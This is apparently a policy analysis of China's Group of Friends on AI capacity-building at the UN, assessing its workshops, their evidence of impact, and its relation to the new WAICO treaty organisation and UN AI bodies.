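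The number of people fits less well. Subtracting the 37 at Tsinghua from the total of over 180 leaves more than 143 for the first workshop. That is nearly four per country, compared with one per country in Beijing. The first workshop may well have drawn larger delegations because the Secretary-General was at its opening. Officials from at least 20 countries attended the third workshop, which would bring the total to more than 200, but Fu said "nearly 200". That difference is small enough that it could be rounding.

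The two totals may also count different groups of people. "Participants" in 2025 could include speakers, UN staff and company employees, while the 2026 figure covers only representatives of member states. Or China may have held a separate seminar in Beijing before May 2025, outside the numbered series. There is no public record of one, and it would bring the number of workshops by May 2026 to four, unless Fu left out the 2024 workshop because it took place before the group was formed.

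Xinhua's Chinese report of Fu's 2025 speech dates both seminars to after the group's founding, while the English text dates them to after the resolution. The English version is more plausible, because the only known Shanghai workshop by the time of the speech took place in September 2024, before the group was founded. The 2026 speech's total of three most likely also includes a workshop that the group cannot have organised, since only two numbered workshops had taken place between its founding and that speech.

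Lists of participants would settle most of this, but none is public. For now, the figures for individual workshops are safer to use than either total. Even an accurate total could count some people twice. For example, Ahmed Saleh, an official at Egypt's foreign ministry who attended in October 2025, had also visited China in May, the month of the second workshop.

### What participants said

Saleh pointed out that China had held three workshops within sixteen months of the resolution, which he called "remarkably fast". "This is not just talk, they are taking real steps," he said, according to the Shanghai government. His goal for the week was closer cooperation on AI between Egypt and China. Dmitry Barovik, a mathematics professor from Belarus, was impressed that, as he saw it, every big Chinese company could build a large language model from scratch. He also valued the mix of countries taking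 part. Zhao reports that John Nusu Nwamanzi, a Kenyan official at the second workshop, hoped to take home insights for his country's science and economy.

Chinese official outlets published all these comments, and guests rarely criticise their hosts in the hosts' own press. Nwamanzi spoke on the opening day, before he could judge what he had learned. Saleh praised how quickly China organised the workshops, and Barovik mostly praised the strength of Chinese AI. In these reports, neither describes a skill he had gained or a decision he would now make differently.

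Renan Gaya, who is responsible for data and AI at Brazil's public-management ministry, was more guarded at the opening of the fourth workshop. According to China Daily's *Harnessing AI to narrow world tech gap* (2026), he warned of "new forms of technological dependence" and said countries must build their own capacity or at least reduce strategic dependencies. He also praised China for sharing open-source models and training, which in his view help other countries do that. His concern is similar to that of the Zambian officials who set conditions for Chinese suppliers.

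### How to tell whether the workshops build capacity

None of the five workshops appears to have been independently evaluated. There is also no public record of a participant's government attributing a follow-up project, a new law or a policy change to one of them. Xinhua reported that China released a progress report on the Action Plan in October 2026, but that is a government's account of its own programme. The lack of evidence does not show that the workshops failed, because officials often use what they learn in internal memos and meetings that outsiders never see.

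In November 2026, the UN's Scientific Panel published a brief on AI capacity-building that offers a better measure of training than attendance. It finds that access to AI does not in itself ensure that a country benefits. Figures for computing power, models and training are only a partial measure, according to the summary in the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. Expertise, relevant data, effective institutions and the ability to evaluate and govern AI systems also matter.

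AI systems perform much worse in many languages that are scarce in their training data, and in some of these languages users can get around the safety protections more easily. A ministry that sees a demonstration in English or Chinese learns little about how well the product will work for a farmer who writes in Amharic. The panel proposes that countries develop test sets with native speakers and check the systems themselves.

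The panel also finds that a country can gain AI capacity without building a frontier model (one of the most advanced). It can use existing systems or adapt openly available models with rented computing power and carefully chosen local data, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). This suits a programme of short workshops, because a week is enough to explain those choices to an official. The panel adds that data and its governance have the highest reuse value but attract the least investment. A workshop can explain why a country should collect data, but someone in that country still has to pay for the collection.

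China's assistant foreign minister, Liu Bin, set a similarly demanding standard at the fourth workshop. He said capacity-building should give developing countries the underlying abilities to develop on their own and use AI on real problems, rather than being "unilateral provision", according to Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026). By that standard, too, the number of officials who attended is only a starting point for judging the workshops.

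There is better evidence of what participants did after a separate Chinese course. In April 2026, lecturers from ten African countries went to Beijing for training run by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence with Peking University and an African Union research council, where they practised using open-source software for running AI on different kinds of chips. In May one of them, Kedir Yassin Hussen, spent six days teaching colleagues and students at the University of Gondar in Ethiopia, using the Beijing curriculum and the programme's computing resources. China Economic Net's *Can China-Africa AI cooperation turn access into local capability?* (2026) also reports that other lecturers had begun teaching what they learned, and that several African universities had signed agreements with the academy or were negotiating them.

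These claims come from the software project and the research council, which both have an interest in the programme's success, and a state-run news site published them. But they include a name, a place and a month, so an outsider can check them with the university. Nothing comparable is available for the group's workshops. The course's task was also easier, because a lecturer can start teaching what they learned at once, while an official may wait years to work on a relevant law or purchase.

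For officials, the evidence would have to come from their ministries. A returning participant might persuade a health ministry to test a chatbot with native speakers before buying it, or to reject one that fails. A government might write such tests into its purchasing rules, or hire a small team to adapt an open model to local records. Each of these steps would leave a document or a budget line. An evaluator would still have to check whether the workshop caused the change, because governments that send people to AI courses are probably working on AI already. Comparing them with similar governments that sent nobody would help, as would interviewing the participants. The 37 people who went to Tsinghua have been home for more than a year and a half, so an evaluator could already ask them what they have used.

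## The group beside China's new AI organisation and the UN's own AI bodies

In July 2026, China and 28 other states signed an agreement to found WAICO, a treaty organisation that lists AI capacity-building as its first task. By then, the group of friends had been meeting on the same subject for nineteen months. Unlike the group, WAICO has a legal basis, a public list of signatories and a seat in Shanghai, so the group's remaining role is open to question.

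### A treaty organisation in Shanghai

China proposed the organisation in July 2025, and no country had publicly said it would join until the signing ceremony on 16 July 2026, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The agreement makes WAICO an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). WAICO is not a UN body, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. Lingua Sinica's *AI Engagement Activity* lists all 29 signatories and notes that none is a major Western economy.

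| Region | Signatories on 16 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia |
| Latin America | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela |
| Europe | Belarus, Russia, Serbia |

Eight more states signed two weeks later: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). That brought the total to 37. In November, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun put the number of founding members at 38, Xinhua reported. It is unclear which country is the 38th.

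China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and Guo said China was the first signatory to do so. He still spoke of preparing the organisation and getting it running, so WAICO had probably not started any programmes of its own by then.

In July, Xinhua listed three tasks for WAICO. It will give priority to capacity-building, through policy exchange, technical cooperation, training and joint research. It will also match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, help members apply AI across their economies and encourage shared open-source projects. Finally, it will support the UN and help carry out the Global Digital Compact. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a post-Soviet telecommunications body, adds harmonising technical standards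 to the list. China has by far the largest AI industry of the known signatories, so it would be the supplier in most matches.

The agreement also sets out how WAICO will make decisions and admit members. According to Xinhua, membership will not affect a state's cooperation with others or put "unnecessary" limits on its AI development. That will reassure governments that also buy from American companies, but it suggests WAICO will ask little of its members. The official accounts of the signing and ratification don't mention a budget or membership fees.

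| | Group of friends | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Informal arrangement | Agreement that states sign and ratify |
| Members | China and Zambia; no public list of others | 38 founding members by China's count, 37 of them identifiable |
| Members' duties | None known | Those in the agreement, which China presents as light |
| Resources | No known budget or secretariat | Headquarters in Shanghai; no known budget |
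| Link to the UN | Meets at UN headquarters and cites UN texts | Outside the UN, with a stated aim of supporting it |

### Who will do the practical work

No official statement appears to divide the work between the group and WAICO. At the Chinese mission's briefing in New York on 31 July, Fu said WAICO would complement the UN's work by focusing on capacity-building, policy dialogue, technical cooperation and AI applications, China Daily reported. That description also covers nearly everything the group has done, since its meetings are a form of policy dialogue and its workshops a form of capacity-building.

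Later Chinese statements also favour WAICO. In September, the foreign ministry linked the fourth workshop to WAICO. In November, Guo said WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South.

The group does have the advantage of reaching governments that have not joined WAICO. Of the nine countries China Daily named at the group's launch, five (Brazil, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Russia) signed the WAICO agreement, but Egypt, France, the United Kingdom and the United States are not among the 37 known signatories. Neither are Spain and Costa Rica, whose ambassadors spoke at the group's 2025 meeting, or Nigeria and Uganda, which sponsored resolution 78/311 alongside Zambia. Diplomats from any of these countries can attend a meeting at UN headquarters without their parliaments having to ratify an agreement.

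WAICO and Chinese ministries will most likely take over the training and the technical projects, while the group remains a place in New York where China and Zambia can talk to everyone else. That would be a smaller role than Fu described in May 2026, when he wanted the group to "mobilize more resources". If the next workshop doesn't carry the group's name, that would be an early sign of this shift.

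### The group within China's AI diplomacy

The group was a small part of China's AI diplomacy even before WAICO. In September 2024, three weeks before Wang proposed the group, China and African governments agreed on a digital technology cooperation centre and 20 digital projects, according to Lingua Sinica. In July 2025, China signed an agreement with Brazil for a joint centre on AI applications. That summer, Xi proposed a similar centre to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian security and economic bloc. In January 2026, China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) announced a digital academy and an AI industry centre. Some of these initiatives may achieve little, but each has named partners and something specific to build.

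Xi made the largest training promise, the 5,000 places over five years, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after the WAICO signing. To provide an average of 1,000 places a year, China would need about 27 workshops a year the size of the group's second, which had 37 participants. It held four numbered workshops in the two years to September 2026. China will therefore have to run much larger courses, teach online or count training by many other ministries and universities. The group could help to find candidates, but it could not organise training on this scale.

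In October 2026, China published a progress report on its Action Plan at a forum in Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing. According to China News Service, a state news agency, the report reviews two years of results and cases, and describes access to technology as the starting point and independent development as the goal. Asked about the report, Guo named the founding of the group as one of three Chinese steps in 2024, along with resolution 78/311 and the Action Plan. He did not mention Zambia or credit any later result to the group, and he ended by inviting more countries to join WAICO. A spokesperson's short answer is weak evidence of what the whole report contains, but it fits the other signs that China's attention has moved to WAICO.

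A separate Chinese-backed group has a similar name. The Group of Friends of Global Governance in Geneva, which covers much more than AI, held a seminar on 7 July 2026 on "AI for good and for all", a phrase from the Action Plan's title. Xinhua reported that more than 200 people attended, including American, British and French officials. Zambia's representative in Geneva and Gill, the UN technology envoy, both spoke. The seminar was not a meeting of the New York group, but it shows that China can gather an audience on the same subject without that group.

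### The UN's panel, dialogue and network

The General Assembly set the terms for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025. In its preliminary report, published in July 2026, the panel commits to weighing AI's risks and opportunities without undue optimism or pessimism. The dialogue held its first meeting that month, in Geneva. The panel and the dialogue both exclude military AI, as does resolution 78/311.

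Fu told the group in May 2026 that it should help advance both bodies. No published account of its meetings describes a formal role for it in either, such as a seat or a regular report. Its members could still contribute informally, for example by agreeing on a joint statement for the dialogue or inviting the panel's scientists to New York to discuss their November brief on capacity-building. There is no public record of the group having done either of these things.

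A newer UN project is closer to the group's own work. On 5 July 2026, officials in Geneva launched the Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, according to Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026). China's deputy representative there, Shen Jian, welcomed the network and called for more sustained cooperation on training and applications. A Fudan University centre is a founding member. The two could work together well, because the network's institutions can teach and do research while the group's diplomats can tell their capitals what is on offer, but Xinhua's report does not mention the group.

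The idea for the network came from the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. In a 2026 article on the UN as the "main channel" for governing AI (*以联合国为"主渠道"的全球人工智能治理进程*), Fudan scholars Jiang Tianjiao and Jiang Junji write that the body recommended a capacity development network and a global AI fund in September 2024. The fund has made less visible progress than the network. The Secretary-General's 2025 report on financing dealt with voluntary options, under which no government would have to contribute. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of such a fund paying for any projects. A ministry that needs computing power therefore still has to pay for it from its own budget or seek help from a foreign government, a development bank or a company.

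The group is also one of many UN-related AI efforts. Jiang and Jiang cite a UN survey, published in July 2025, that counted 729 AI projects across 53 UN bodies. Nearly 100 countries had completed, begun or planned an AI-readiness assessment by UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. Jiang and Jiang criticise the UN system for overlapping mandates and poor coordination. Another forum could add to that problem, or reduce it slightly by advising smaller missions on which programmes suit them. The published accounts of the group's meetings do not describe it giving such advice.

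### What China wants from it

Chinese officials present the group and WAICO as ways to give developing countries fair access to AI and a voice in governing it. Economic Daily, a state-run newspaper, argued in November 2026 that these countries are badly under-represented and that AI governance is too fragmented. Jiang and Jiang describe the group as outside help for the UN's capacity-building, alongside projects by Microsoft, Italy and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. They use "main channel" to mean that the UN should connect these efforts and align their norms without claiming sole control.

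The group's record supports the claim about access better than the claim about voice. Its meetings are open to governments that disagree with China, and a ministry with few resources can send an official to a workshop. But China seems to set most of the programme. Developing countries have spoken at the meetings, though there is little sign yet that this changed the group's plans.

WAICO complicates the claim about the UN's role as the main channel, because China's 2023 Initiative had supported talks on such an institution within the UN. Jiang and Jiang, whose article appeared two months before the signing, list competition from bodies outside the UN as an obstacle to that role. Their argument applies to Chinese-led bodies as much as to Western ones, so it covers WAICO unless WAICO coordinates closely with the UN.

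Fu still calls the UN the "main channel", and Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of the Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Gill was more careful at the July briefing. He praised the Shanghai conference for making capacity-building an international priority, but said the UN "should remain the inclusive home for AI governance", China Daily reported.

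Lingua Sinica sees the same events as an effort to spread norms that put the state ahead of the citizen. It traces WAICO's "people-centered approach" to Xi's Initiative, which it says casts Beijing as the champion of developing nations against Western-dominated standards. It also argues that "respecting national sovereignty" typically signals state-centred rules in Chinese official usage.

The group's omissions lend this some support. Resolution 78/311 refers repeatedly to human rights, but none of the seven issues or five recommendations from the group's 2025 meeting mentions them. On the other hand, Zambian officials also talk about sovereignty, and they use it to set conditions for Chinese suppliers. A government can invoke sovereignty to protect itself from critics at home or to protect the country from dependence on a foreign company, and only the policies that follow show which.

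Lingua Sinica's warning that "friendship" brings an expectation of political accommodation is harder to test. No account of the group's meetings describes a state being asked to back China on another matter in return for training. Such requests would normally be made in private, so their absence from press reports proves little. A better test would compare changes in participants' UN votes after they receive help with changes in the votes of similar countries that received none. That comparison could still mislead, because governments already close to China are more likely to take part.

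### The United States and countries with several partners

American policy has become much less friendly to international AI governance since 2024, when the United States co-sponsored resolution 78/311 and attended the group's launch. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejects any attempt by international bodies to impose centralised control and global governance of AI. Jiang and Jiang quote him as evidence of American unilateralism and argue that Washington prefers to lead by getting other countries to adopt its technology and standards.

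China stands to gain in the same way if developing countries build on Chinese open models and hire Chinese companies. Magliveras, a professor of international law in Greece, compares the two countries' rivalry over AI to the Cold War rivalry between Washington and Moscow (2026). The group is a minor part of that contest. It cannot regulate anything, so Kratsios's objection hardly applies to it, and an American diplomat can attend without conceding anything. WAICO could matter more to Washington if its work on technical standards makes Chinese systems the easier choice for 38 countries. American officials attended the Geneva seminar in July 2026, but the United States is not among WAICO's known signatories.

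Many developing countries avoid choosing between the two. Kenya signed the WAICO agreement, and the Kenya School of Government in Nairobi houses a digital and AI skills centre set up by Microsoft, the Kenyan technology ministry and the UN Development Programme. Tanzania also signed, after a 2025 UNESCO assessment found that its national AI strategy draws on UNESCO's ethics recommendation. Officials from these countries can take a course in Beijing and another from an American company in the same year, so Cold War comparisons fit their governments poorly.

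Their diplomats tend to judge partners by what they supply. At the July briefing, Pakistan's ambassador, Asim Iftikhar Ahmad, welcomed WAICO but said developing countries need more than finished AI products. According to China Daily, he said they also need the data, computing capacity, models, tools and technical support to develop and adapt AI themselves. The group can supply almost none of this directly. But attending requires little of a government, which is reason enough to keep going while larger offers are developed elsewhere.

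### Development and human control

In September 2026, twenty countries and the European Union called for AI to remain under human control and for governments to explore an international standards body. They were concerned with keeping powerful systems safe, while the Group of Friends aims to help more countries use AI. Xi also spoke of keeping AI secure and under human control in his Shanghai speech that July, and the WAICO agreement lists safety among its aims. But safety is not one of the three tasks that Xinhua set out for WAICO, and the Group of Friends has not made it a theme of any meeting since the group's launch.

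The two agendas depend on each other more than this suggests. An international standard for human control would do little in a country where nobody can check whether an imported system meets it. Testers would need training, and rich countries that want the standard to work everywhere would have a reason to help pay for that training. The group could offer it without waiting for governments to agree on a new body.
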